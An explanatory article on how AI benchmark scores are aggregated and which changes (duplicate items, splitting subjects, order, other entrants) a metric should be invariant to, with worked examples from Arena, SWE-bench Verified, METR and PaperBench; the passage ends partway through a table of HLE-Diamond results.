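# Invariance requirements for evaluation metrics and the AI benchmarks that violate them

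## What a benchmark score is and what it means for it to be invariant

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. It consists of many small trials, but most readers see only one number per model, such as a percentage or a rating. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the trial results into that number. Two testers with the same results can rank the models differently if they use different rules. Even under a single rule, the ranking can change after an edit that looks like mere bookkeeping, such as including a question twice. A metric is invariant to a change if the change leaves the scores, or at least the ranking, the same.

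### Two kinds of data

Results come in two forms. One is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is the smallest unit that receives its own score, such as an exam question or a programming task. A suite is a group of items that a tester reports together. The table below has three imaginary models and four questions, with a 1 for each right answer.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean |
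| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The other form is a list of matches between models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known source, a website (now called Arena) where a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but each vote only compares two models and gives neither a score of its own.

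*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses the same mathematics for the table and the match list by treating each task as a player that a model can beat or lose to. A requirement for one form therefore usually has a counterpart in the other. For example, copying a question in the table corresponds to copying an opponent in the match list.

### From results to a score

The simplest rule for a table is the plain mean:

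score = (sum of the model's item scores) / (number of items)

Model A gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. This mean gives every score equal weight, which is also a choice, though a less visible one than setting different weights. A weighted mean multiplies each score by its weight before adding them up, and the weights add up to 1. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, is a weighted mean. Its fifth version, from October 2026, gives 15% to the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and 10% to the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model with 40 points on the first and 60 on the second gets 0.15 × 40 + 0.10 × 60 = 12 points towards its total. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that benchmark designers typically choose such weights arbitrarily.

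For matches, the simplest rule is the win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (matches played)

If A wins 7 of 10 matches against B and 9 of 10 against C, its win rate is 16/20 = 0.80. If the organiser had paired A with B all twenty times, A's expected win rate would have been only 0.70. This matters in practice because Chiang and colleagues schedule more matches between models of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain. They correct for the uneven pairing by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the probability of that pairing.

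Rating systems take the strength of the opposition into account. The Elo system comes from chess. Before a match between models with ratings a and b, the expected result for the first model is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

and after the match its rating becomes

a + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each user, takes K = 32. With ratings of 1600 and 1500, E is 0.64, so the stronger model gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses. Its opponent moves by the same amount the other way. Each update starts from the latest ratings, so the final numbers depend on the order of the matches.

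The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve and fits all the matches at once. Each entrant has a strength θ, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A has won 7 of 10 matches against B and there are no other data, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts each strength θ to the Elo scale with the formula 1500 + (400/ln 10) × θ, which makes the gap about 147 points.

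Elo and Bradley–Terry differ more in procedure than in aim. Balduzzi and colleagues derive the Elo update as one step of gradient descent (a small move in the direction that reduces the error fastest) on the log loss. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the actual result. A Bradley–Terry fit minimises the total log loss over all matches. Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, reasoning that most models, unlike chess players, stay the same between matches. The site later published its ranking code under the name LMArena, and that code still uses Bradley–Terry.

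Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that, at the best fit, each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Bradley–Terry and the win rate can therefore rank models differently only if some pairs meet more often than others.

The form of the data does not determine the scoring rule, because a table of item results can be either averaged or converted into matches between models. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, extracts 633,252 wins and losses from the answers of 29 models and fits Bradley–Terry to them. A question that all the models answer correctly has no winner, so it does not affect the fit. The resulting ranking differs from the ranking by average. Llama 3.1 405B ranks 24th by rating but higher by average, which *DiagnosticIQ* attributes to the model answering many easy questions correctly and then losing to models that solve harder ones.

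### Three strengths of invariance

Write x for the data, f for the aggregation rule and f(x) for the resulting list of scores. Let T be some change to the data, such as putting the questions in another order. The rule f is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every possible x. One data set on which the scores stay put proves little, while one on which they move is enough to refute the claim.

This is the strongest version, in which every score is unchanged. The plain mean meets this requirement when T reorders the questions. A weaker version requires only that the differences between models stay the same, so f may add the same constant to every score. For example, if scores are counts of right answers and the tester adds a fifth question that all three imaginary models solve, the counts go from 3, 2 and 1 to 4, 3 and 2, and the differences stay the same. The weakest version requires only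 that the ranking stay the same. Adding that fifth question changes the means from 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, so A's lead over B shrinks from 25 points to 20, but the ranking doesn't change. Each version implies the weaker ones. If T adds or removes a model, the comparison covers only the models present both before and after.

For ratings, the difference between the first two versions has some practical importance. Adding 100 to every Elo rating changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine where zero lies, and it has to be set by convention. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other puzzles, gives 1000 to whichever model comes first in the alphabet. *DiagnosticIQ* sets the average at 1500. Under that second convention, two models might start at 1550 and 1450 before a third enters, 300 points weaker than the second. If all the results fit the formula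 exactly, the first two ratings rise to about 1667 and 1567, although neither model has improved and the gap between them is still 100.

Arena had a related problem when newer models changed the average of the field. Since 18 November 2026, it has anchored the scores on its leaderboard for agents (models that act through tools) to a set of established models, so that a score no longer falls just because the average has moved, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Anchoring of this kind fixes the position of the scale but does not by itself fix the gaps between models.

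A rank change caused by sampling noise does not violate invariance. If two models swap places after a thousand new votes arrive, the data have changed in substance, so the ranking is allowed to change. Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank. This is the range of places that the confidence intervals allow, and it shows how far noise alone could move a model. It does not cover shifts from other causes, such as entering the same question twice.

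### Which changes should make no difference

We can write f(T(x)) = f(x) for any change T, even an absurd one such as deleting every question that model A got wrong. Anyone who requires a score to be invariant under T must therefore argue that T leaves both the models' ability and the purpose of the test unchanged. Most disputes are about the purpose.

Balduzzi and colleagues note that the determinant of a matrix is useful because it is the same in every basis, and that the speed of light is fundamental because it is the same in every inertial frame. Finding such invariants requires first identifying which transformations occur naturally. In learning systems, they argue, the overwhelming source of symmetry is redundancy. Nobody can tell from the parameters of two neural networks whether they behave differently. Developers produce test environments by varying the settings of a template, or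 use other learning agents as the test. Collections of agents and tasks therefore fill up with an arbitrary number of members that do much the same job. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should not change when somebody adds a redundant copy, a requirement that the plain mean and Elo both fail.

The premise has held up well. *BenchScope* (2026) examined the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and found that the six scores contain only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, order the models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 in every subgroup tested. But a high correlation among today's models does not prove that two tests measure the same thing. Their scores may rise together because large models do better at everything,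 then diverge for a model built differently. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which cannot detect a difference between tasks unless it affects the results of the agents being evaluated.

The conclusion is more contested. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) accept the requirement for copies of agents but reject it for copies of tasks, because a rule that ignores task copies prevents the evaluator from giving some tasks more weight. In their pentathlon example, an organiser who cares twice as much about tennis as about archery could enter tennis twice, but such a rule would ignore the second entry. The copy here reflects the purpose of the test, so the argument for ignoring it fails. This objection is strong against rules that derive all their weights from the data, but weaker where the evaluator can state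 the weights openly, as Artificial Analysis does, and so doesn't need to repeat tasks to show which matter more. Berriaud and Wattenhofer roughly agree. They argue that equal treatment of tasks was never worth defending in the way that equal treatment of voters is, and that near-copies should share some of their weight.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) distinguishes exact copies of a benchmark from closely related benchmarks. Listing the same benchmark twice adds no information, and if all entries are weighted equally, it gives one set of measurements more influence. A closely related benchmark also adds new measurements, which would be wasted if it were discarded. It is therefore plausible to require full invariance to exact copies, but for near-copies it is more sensible to require a limit on their joint influence.

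### Why invariance is not enough

A rule that gives every model a score of zero satisfies every invariance in its strongest version, because f(T(x)) = 0 = f(x) for any data x and any change T. But the rule is worthless. It is also continuous, meaning that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the result, which is the second property Balduzzi and colleagues ask for. Only their third property, that a method should agree with intuition in basic cases, excludes the rule, and they admit that this property is hard to formalise.

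So a metric also has to be sensitive to real differences, and some requirements of this kind are precise. Berriaud and Wattenhofer require every task to have a weight above zero, so in a weighted mean, a better result on any task raises the score. Lanctot and colleagues discuss Condorcet consistency, which requires a model that beats every other model head to head to rank first. Elo fails this requirement in their pentathlon, where agent C beats both A and B in a majority of the events but receives the same rating as A, which beats only B.

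Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) documents two flawed scores. The Steerability score for agents used to record only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user had corrected it. Under such a rule, a model that needed 100 corrections and acted on 90 would have scored 0.90, while one that needed two and acted on one would have scored 0.50, with no credit for getting things right the first time. On 30 September 2026, Arena began to count every turn that it could judge. Two weeks later, it fixed a similar fault in a score for command-line use, which had counted only sessions where something went wrong. Both old scores were invariant to the addition of any number of flawless sessions, which they should not have been, because flawless sessions are evidence of ability.

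### Two other meanings of the word

In psychometrics, the study of mental testing, "measurement invariance" means that a test works alike across groups of people. Formally, the chance of a given result depends on ability alone once ability is known:

P(result | ability, group) = P(result | ability)

An arithmetic problem about cricket scores may violate invariance, because a pupil who knows cricket will find it easier than a pupil who is equally good at arithmetic but doesn't know cricket. This violation comes from the question and the people who answer it, and can occur without any aggregation rule.

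A model's robustness is different from a score's invariance. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when somebody rephrases the prompt. HELM Classic, a large suite from Stanford, measured this by altering its test questions in several ways. Its successor dropped that step, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023). Failing on a rephrased question is a weakness in the model, and a good score should reflect it. Robustness does, however, affect which questions count as duplicates. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), models become more robust to surface variation as their training data grow, which makes it redundant to test them repeatedly on problems with the same structure. Two rewordings of a question may therefore be separate items for a weak model but duplicates for a strong one.

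### The requirements

Six kinds of change are common in AI benchmarks. There is a better case for ignoring some than others, and they do not all require the same strength of invariance. For example, we can hardly expect every number to stay the same when the units change.

| Requirement | The change | What should stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of items | An item, or a near-copy of it, enters the suite again | The scores; for near-copies, roughly |
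| Splitting | One piece of work counts as several parts | The scores |
| Joining | Several short tasks count as one long task | The estimate of ability |
| Order | Items, matches or answer options come in another sequence | The scores |
| Other entrants | A model joins, leaves or enters twice | The comparison between any two of the others |
| Units | One benchmark reports its results on another scale | The ranking |

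## Copies and near-copies of test items

Copy invariance for items requires that a score stay the same when the tester enters an item a second time. In the notation above, T adds a column identical to one already in the table. The plain mean fails this requirement, as the example below shows. Two models attempt each of three questions ten times, and each entry is the share of attempts that succeed.

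| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Mean | Mean with Q3 entered twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.600 |

A leads on the original three questions, and B leads once Q3 appears twice. In general, let D be A's lead in total score and d be B's lead on the copied item. With r extra copies, A's lead becomes D − r × d, so the order flips when r exceeds D/d. Here D is 0.1 and d is 0.4, so one copy is enough. If answers are scored only as right or wrong and A is ten questions ahead, flipping the order takes eleven extra copies of a question that only B can solve. A single duplicate is therefore unlikely to change the order in a large suite, but a large group of near-copies can.

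The tester can delete exact copies before averaging, but near-copies are harder to handle. If the tester deletes one item from each pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, a trivial rewording can move a pair below the threshold, so that the question counts twice instead of once.

### When frequency carries information

The pentathlon organiser who entered tennis twice used a copy to express a preference. Copies can also show how often each kind of item occurs in practice, even if nobody included them for that purpose. Suppose that 80% of the messages to a company's help desk are about lost passwords and 20% are about refunds. Model A handles 95% of the password messages and 50% of the refund messages well, while model B handles 80% and 90% well. On a random sample of messages, the expected score is 0.86 for A and 0.82 for B, so the company should choose A. A tester who treated all the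 password messages as copies of one item and all the refund messages as copies of another would get 0.725 for A and 0.85 for B, and would wrongly recommend B.

This way of counting assumes that the questions are random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" whose mean the score estimates (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Common questions will come up repeatedly in such a sample, so deleting the repeats would bias the estimate towards rare ones.

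If the items stand for distinct skills, the number of copies of each shouldn't affect the score. Repeating the stop sign question in a theory test that has one question on each of forty road signs doesn't make it a better test of drivers. So the dispute over copy invariance is about where the copies came from. They should count if they were sampled from the kind of use that the score is supposed to predict. Few benchmarks meet this condition, though many appear to.

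SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from twelve popular Python projects. A model has to write a fix for each problem that passes the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the problems and the five smallest about 8%. A ten-point improvement on Django alone therefore raises a model's overall score by almost five points, while the same improvement on all five of the smallest projects raises it by about 0.8.

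Django's share reflects the choice of twelve projects and the builders' filters, not a survey of what programmers do. The builders kept only code changes that maintainers had accepted and that also altered the project's tests, and annotators later discarded tasks with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. The research group Epoch AI counts 850 Django tasks among the 2,294 in the full SWE-bench, or 37%. The annotators' filtering raised that share to nearly half without any change in how programmers spend their time, so either figure is hard to defend as a measure of Django's importance.

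Newer benchmarks draw their tasks from more projects. SWE-bench-Live started with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, according to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025). *MemTrace* (2026) lists 113 tasks from 91 projects for the DeepSWE benchmark, so no project can account for more than 23 of them.

It is less clear how much the concentration distorts the ranking. *BenchScope* analysed which of the 500 tasks each of 134 agents solved, and split the variation between agents into independent components. The component that separates Django from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Agents that do well on Django mostly do well on the other projects too, so counting the projects equally would probably change few ranks among these agents, but it could greatly change the rank of a model trained specifically on Django.

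Arena's prompts are arguably closer to a sample of real use, because visitors type whatever they like. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 matches from May to December 2024. It counts two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, have a similarity of at least 0.7. Arena chose this threshold after checking examples by hand. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on an earlier day. Variants of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data, or roughly 7,500 matches, and Arena de-duplicates these when it calculates the final rankings.

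This makes more sense if the aim is to compare abilities, because two replies to "hi" reveal little about either model. It would be odd if the only aim were to predict which model people prefer in everyday use, since people do greet chatbots. There is a stronger case for discounting prompts such as "how many r's are in strawberry", which visitors type because they know many models get it wrong. Such prompts were especially common in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and the share of fresh prompts fell sharply. They are frequent on Arena because people go there to test models, so their frequency there is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

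Many of the remaining duplicates come from visitors who send the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Excluding same-day repeats raises the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Arena welcomes the repeats because they let the same person judge more models on the same prompt. But ten such votes still reflect one person's taste, which affects the error bars.

### How much redundancy benchmarks contain

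Two items can resemble each other in their wording or in which models solve them. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures both. Its text measure captures how similar the questions are in meaning. Its ranking measure is the correlation between the models' results on two items, averaged over the suite. Many language-model benchmarks show high overlap on both measures. Only the results matter for the score, so two questions that look alike are not copies in the sense defined here if different models solve them.

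Topic turns out to be a poor guide to which items behave alike. *BenchScope* summarises redundancy with a number called effective dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the variation between models that fall on each independent component, then

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This is 1 if all items order the models in the same way, and 2 if two components carry half of the variation each. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, a sample of 100 tasks that all use the same software library has an effective dimensionality of about 18. A sample of 100 tasks from seven libraries has about 19, which is hardly more. But when the researchers picked the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure, the number fell to about 10. Shared libraries, difficulty and the length of the solution together explain only 10.6% of the variance in how strongly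 the tasks correlate. (The absolute numbers are too high, as *BenchScope* acknowledges: only about eight of BigCodeBench's components stand out from chance.)

Test categories with different names can also overlap in what they measure. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools correctly, has 20 categories, but *BenchScope* finds that they form seven groups across 109 models. Three of the categories are simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, and scores on them have correlations of up to 0.84.

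In the same study, the researchers removed MMLU-Pro, which nearly duplicates BBH, from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leading model fell to fourth place, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. However, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and the rank correlation between the old and new lists was 0.946 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order). Redundancy of this kind leaves the broad order intact but can change the order of models with close scores, including which one ranks first.

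Other studies measure how few items a tester needs to rank models much as the full benchmark does. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), on models that process images as well as text, ranks models on a random share of a benchmark's items, calculates the correlation with the full ranking, and averages the result over 100 draws. *Qwen-Scope* measures the same kind of agreement as the subset grows, and rates a benchmark as more redundant if the agreement rises early. It also estimates redundancy without testing any models, by counting the distinct features that the questions activate inside a single language model. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the one from actual results, so developers could use it to look for redundancy before running a full evaluation.

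These subset tests don't isolate copying, though. Suppose one model correctly answers 70% of 10,000 unrelated questions and another answers 60%. On a random 1,000 of them, the gap will be about 10 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the subset will almost always rank the models correctly. The benchmark would look highly redundant although no question resembles any other. A high redundancy figure shows that the tester could save money by using fewer questions, but not that any skill counts twice.

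*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) bears more directly on double counting. It tests how well scores on each of twelve benchmarks can be predicted from scores on the other eleven, holding out one model at a time. Predictability varies widely. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench are the most strongly correlated pair, while some other benchmarks are hard to predict and therefore add separate evidence. The audit warns against taking a plain average of such a mixture, but notes that a highly predictable benchmark may be worth keeping to represent an ability that several benchmarks share.

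### Error bars that are too narrow

Copies can bias the mean, and they can also make a score look more precise than it is. The usual standard error of a mean is

SE = √(variance of the item scores / n)

where n is the number of items, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the tester now enters every question four times, the mean is still 70%, so there is no bias. But n has risen to 400 and the standard error has fallen to 2.3 points, even though the tester has learnt nothing new.

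Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. The tester first sorts the items into clusters of related questions, such as all the questions about one passage of text. Then

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum if the model does better than average on both items or worse than average on both. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the standard error is almost the same as under the usual formula. In the example with every question entered four times, the extra term brings the standard error back up to exactly 4.6 points.

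Miller calculated both versions for real models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, with several questions per passage. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which is how many unrelated questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
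| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives much less independent evidence. Repeated attempts at the same question are also copies in this sense. If a model answers each of N questions K times, the tester should first average the K scores for each question, because counting them as K × N separate results would overstate the precision. To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and clustering the differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing the two averages, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations,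 argues that the statistics had been available for decades but testers lacked a standard implementation.

Clustering corrects the width of the interval but does not move its centre. In the example with Q3 entered twice, B would still lead by 0.600 to 0.525. Likewise, if a tester clustered SWE-bench Verified by project, Django would still make up nearly half of the average. The error bar would also be doubtful, because the method needs many clusters and SWE-bench Verified has only twelve, of very unequal size.

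### METR's weights for families of tasks

To reduce the bias, the tester has to change the weights. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has done this for its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's results on about 230 tasks, which belong to about 80 families of one to twenty similar tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give the example of a crossword family, where one task is to create a 3×3 puzzle and another a 5×5 puzzle. They reduce the weight of large families because results within a family are correlated and they want the suite to be diverse.

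The weight of each task is

weight = (family size)^(−1/2)

A family of n tasks therefore has a total weight of n/√n = √n. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family's total is 4. The total would be 16 without weights, and 1 if the whole family counted as a single task. The original suite had 66 tasks of less than a minute in five families, and 97 longer software tasks in 46 families. The short tasks make up 40% of these two groups by count and about 21% by weight, assuming that the families within each group are equally large.

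The rule reduces the effect of copies but does not remove it. If METR entered a lone task twice as a family of two, the total weight would rise from 1 to 1.41, whereas copy invariance requires it to stay at 1. Splitting one task's weight across the whole family would achieve that, but it would treat a 5×5 crossword as if it added nothing to a 3×3 one. The right discount depends on how closely the results within a family agree. By Miller's figures, ten versions of an MGSM problem are equivalent to about 2.8 unrelated questions, not far from √10 ≈ 3.2. The average DROP passage has about 16 questions, which are equivalent to only 1.8, while the square root gives 4. For RACE-H, the square root discounts too much, counting 3.3 questions as 1.8 when they are equivalent to 2.8. These figures come from question-and-answer tests rather than agent tasks, but they make it unlikely that a single exponent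 suits every family.

The result also depends on where METR draws the boundaries between families. Splitting the family of 16 into two families of 8 raises the total weight from 4 to 2 × √8 ≈ 5.7, although the tasks are the same. No exponent removes both effects. If each task has a weight of (family size)^(−a), adding a second copy of every task in a family multiplies the family's total by 2^(1−a), and dividing the family into two equal halves multiplies it by 2^a.

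| Exponent a | Total for a family of 16 | Effect of copying every task | Effect of dividing the family in two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no weights) | 16 | × 2 | none |
| 1/2 (METR) | 4 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 1 (full sharing) | 1 | none | × 2 |

The two factors always multiply to 2, so any protection against copies makes the choice of boundaries matter more. The square root makes the two factors equal. Some methods avoid hand-drawn boundaries by calculating the discount from the similarity between items.

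METR computes its error bars by randomly sampling task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. This serves the same purpose as clustering.

METR found that dropping the family weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters far more. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published by METR in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and also revised 53 others. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new task suite and random noise, and says the update showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks the suite should represent. Such a definition would also give METR a basis for deciding how much weight a family of 16 tasks should have.

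## Dividing a benchmark into subjects and a task into graded steps

METR's family weights depend on where METR draws the line between families. The same difficulty arises whenever a tester sorts questions into subjects or lists grading criteria. Split invariance requires that a score stay the same when the tester counts one piece of work as several parts. In the notation above, T replaces a part with smaller parts that together cover exactly the same work, and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

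Testers can divide a benchmark subject such as physics into mechanics and optics. They can also divide a grading criterion within a task, for example by replacing "sends the report to all three managers" with one criterion per manager.

### Micro-averages and macro-averages

Suppose that a suite has 900 law questions, of which a model gets 50% right, and 100 physics questions, of which it gets 90% right. The micro-average is the mean over all items, and the macro-average is the mean of the subject means:

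micro-average = (450 + 90) / 1,000 = 54%

macro-average = (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70%

Now the tester divides physics into mechanics and optics, with 50 questions each, and the model gets 90% right in both. The micro-average is still 54%, but the macro-average rises to (50 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 76.7%. Such a division can reverse a ranking. A second model with 75% in law and 70% in physics has a macro-average of 72.5%, which puts it ahead of the first model's 70%. After the division, the second model has 71.7% and falls behind.

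This does not affect the micro-average, which is calculated over all items regardless of subject. But the micro-average does depend on how many items each subject is split into. Suppose every physics question has three parts, and the tester starts to score each part as a separate item. For simplicity, suppose also that the model gets either all three parts of a question right or all three wrong. Physics now has 300 items, 270 of them right, and the micro-average rises to 720 / 1,200 = 60%.

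| Change | Micro-average | Macro-average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 70% |
| Physics becomes two subjects | 54% | 76.7% |
| Each physics question becomes three items | 60% | 70% |

If we treat each subject as a family, the micro-average corresponds to an exponent of 0 and the macro-average to an exponent of 1. METR chose an exponent halfway between the two.

The micro-average suits items sampled from real use, like the help-desk messages, and the macro-average suits separate skills of equal importance. In many benchmarks, though, the number of questions depends on how many the builders could find, and the number of subjects depends on how they labelled the questions.

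The classic example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 with 57 subjects of unequal size. A macro-average gives each subject 1/57 of the score, or about 1.8%, so a field gains weight when the benchmark's builders divide it into more subjects. A micro-average weights a field by its number of questions. The choice between them is now mostly of historical interest, since language models had passed 90% on MMLU by January 2025 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

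### When one subject dominates

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how well a single accuracy figure represents the parts of a benchmark. They tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Instead of relying on the builders' subject labels, they grouped the items with an algorithm that treats two items as similar if a model spreads its probability over possible outputs in much the same way for both. They then calculated an index called HARMONY:

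Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Here k is the number of groups, wᵢ is the share of items in group i, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that group, and μ is its overall accuracy. The constant b sets how quickly a group loses influence as its accuracy moves away from μ. HARMONY is 1 if all groups are equally large and the model is equally accurate on each. It falls if a few groups hold most of the items, or if accuracy varies a lot between groups.

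Biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that also covers geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science. A model that has mastered biology can therefore score higher than one with a broader knowledge of science.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also removed very similar items from benchmarks, cutting between 5% and 50% of each depending on how low its HARMONY was. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY but changed significantly on those with low HARMONY. This is good evidence that a benchmark's composition affects its scores, but weaker evidence that it affects rankings, since a change that moves all models' scores by a similar amount leaves their order intact.

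HARMONY also depends on how a benchmark is divided. If a benchmark has one group of 900 items and one of 100, and a model is equally accurate on both, HARMONY is 0.47. Splitting the large group into nine groups of 100, with the same accuracy on each, raises HARMONY to 1, although the model and the questions are the same. The algorithm chooses the number of groups, between 2 and 20, so nobody can raise the value simply by relabeling the groups. But it draws the groups separately for each model, so two models' HARMONY values can be based on different divisions of the same benchmark.

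### Fixing a part's weight before dividing it

There is a simple way to make an average invariant to splits. The tester first gives each part a weight W, and whoever divides the part later has to share out W among the pieces. If the pieces have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then

w₁ + w₂ + … = W

In the law and physics example, suppose each subject has a weight of 0.5. If physics is divided into mechanics and optics, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the score is still 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 90 = 70%.

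When a subject is split, each piece's share has to match the influence it already had on the benchmark score. Suppose physics consists of 80 mechanics questions, 95% of them answered correctly, and 20 optics questions, 70% of them answered correctly, so the physics score is still 90%. Shares of 0.4 for mechanics and 0.1 for optics leave the benchmark score at 70%, but equal shares of 0.25 would lower it to 66.25%.

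A rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading work that has no single right answer, can apply this principle at many levels. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and arranged the criteria for each paper as a tree. The replication of the whole paper is at the top, followed by its main contributions, then the components of each contribution, and so on down to the "leaves", which a grader marks as passed or failed. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Every other node's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The rubric writers, who worked with an author of each paper, set the weights by hand, based on a node's importance relative to the other nodes under the same parent, not on its difficulty.

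Starace and colleagues kept dividing nodes until they estimated that an expert could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. How finely they divided a paper therefore depended on the grader's convenience, which shouldn't affect a score. The resulting rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves. The final score is a plain average over papers, so each paper counts for 5%. If they had pooled the leaves instead, the largest rubric would have counted for about 24% and the smallest for 0.8%. In the largest rubric, 1,815 leaves only check whether a particular computation ran.

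The tree preserves a branch's share of the score when the writer splits a criterion by adding children beneath it, but not when the writer replaces it with several siblings. Suppose a node has three children, each with a weight of 1 and therefore a third of the node's score. If the writer adds two criteria beneath one child, that branch keeps its third. If the writer instead replaces the child with two new siblings, each with the usual weight of 1, the two together get half the score. To keep their combined share at a third, the writer would have to give each a weight of ½.

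*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests how well agents build financial spreadsheets, gives each category a fixed total weight, so a category doesn't count for more because it has more checks. If a check doesn't apply to a task, its weight is redistributed among the other checks in its category. The fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard similarly gives five groups of tests 10, 10, 10, 30 and 40% of the score, however many questions they contain, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work.

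Someone still has to choose the weights. *MBABench-2.0* gives 10.36% to the accuracy of the final calculation and 0.08% to the file extension. These weights are sensible, but they are judgements that no invariance requirement could have produced.

The exam HLE-Diamond shows how much can depend on this choice. It is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis published these results in October 2026:

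| Weight of reasoning / knowledge | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 (the published score) | 68 | 64 | 4 |
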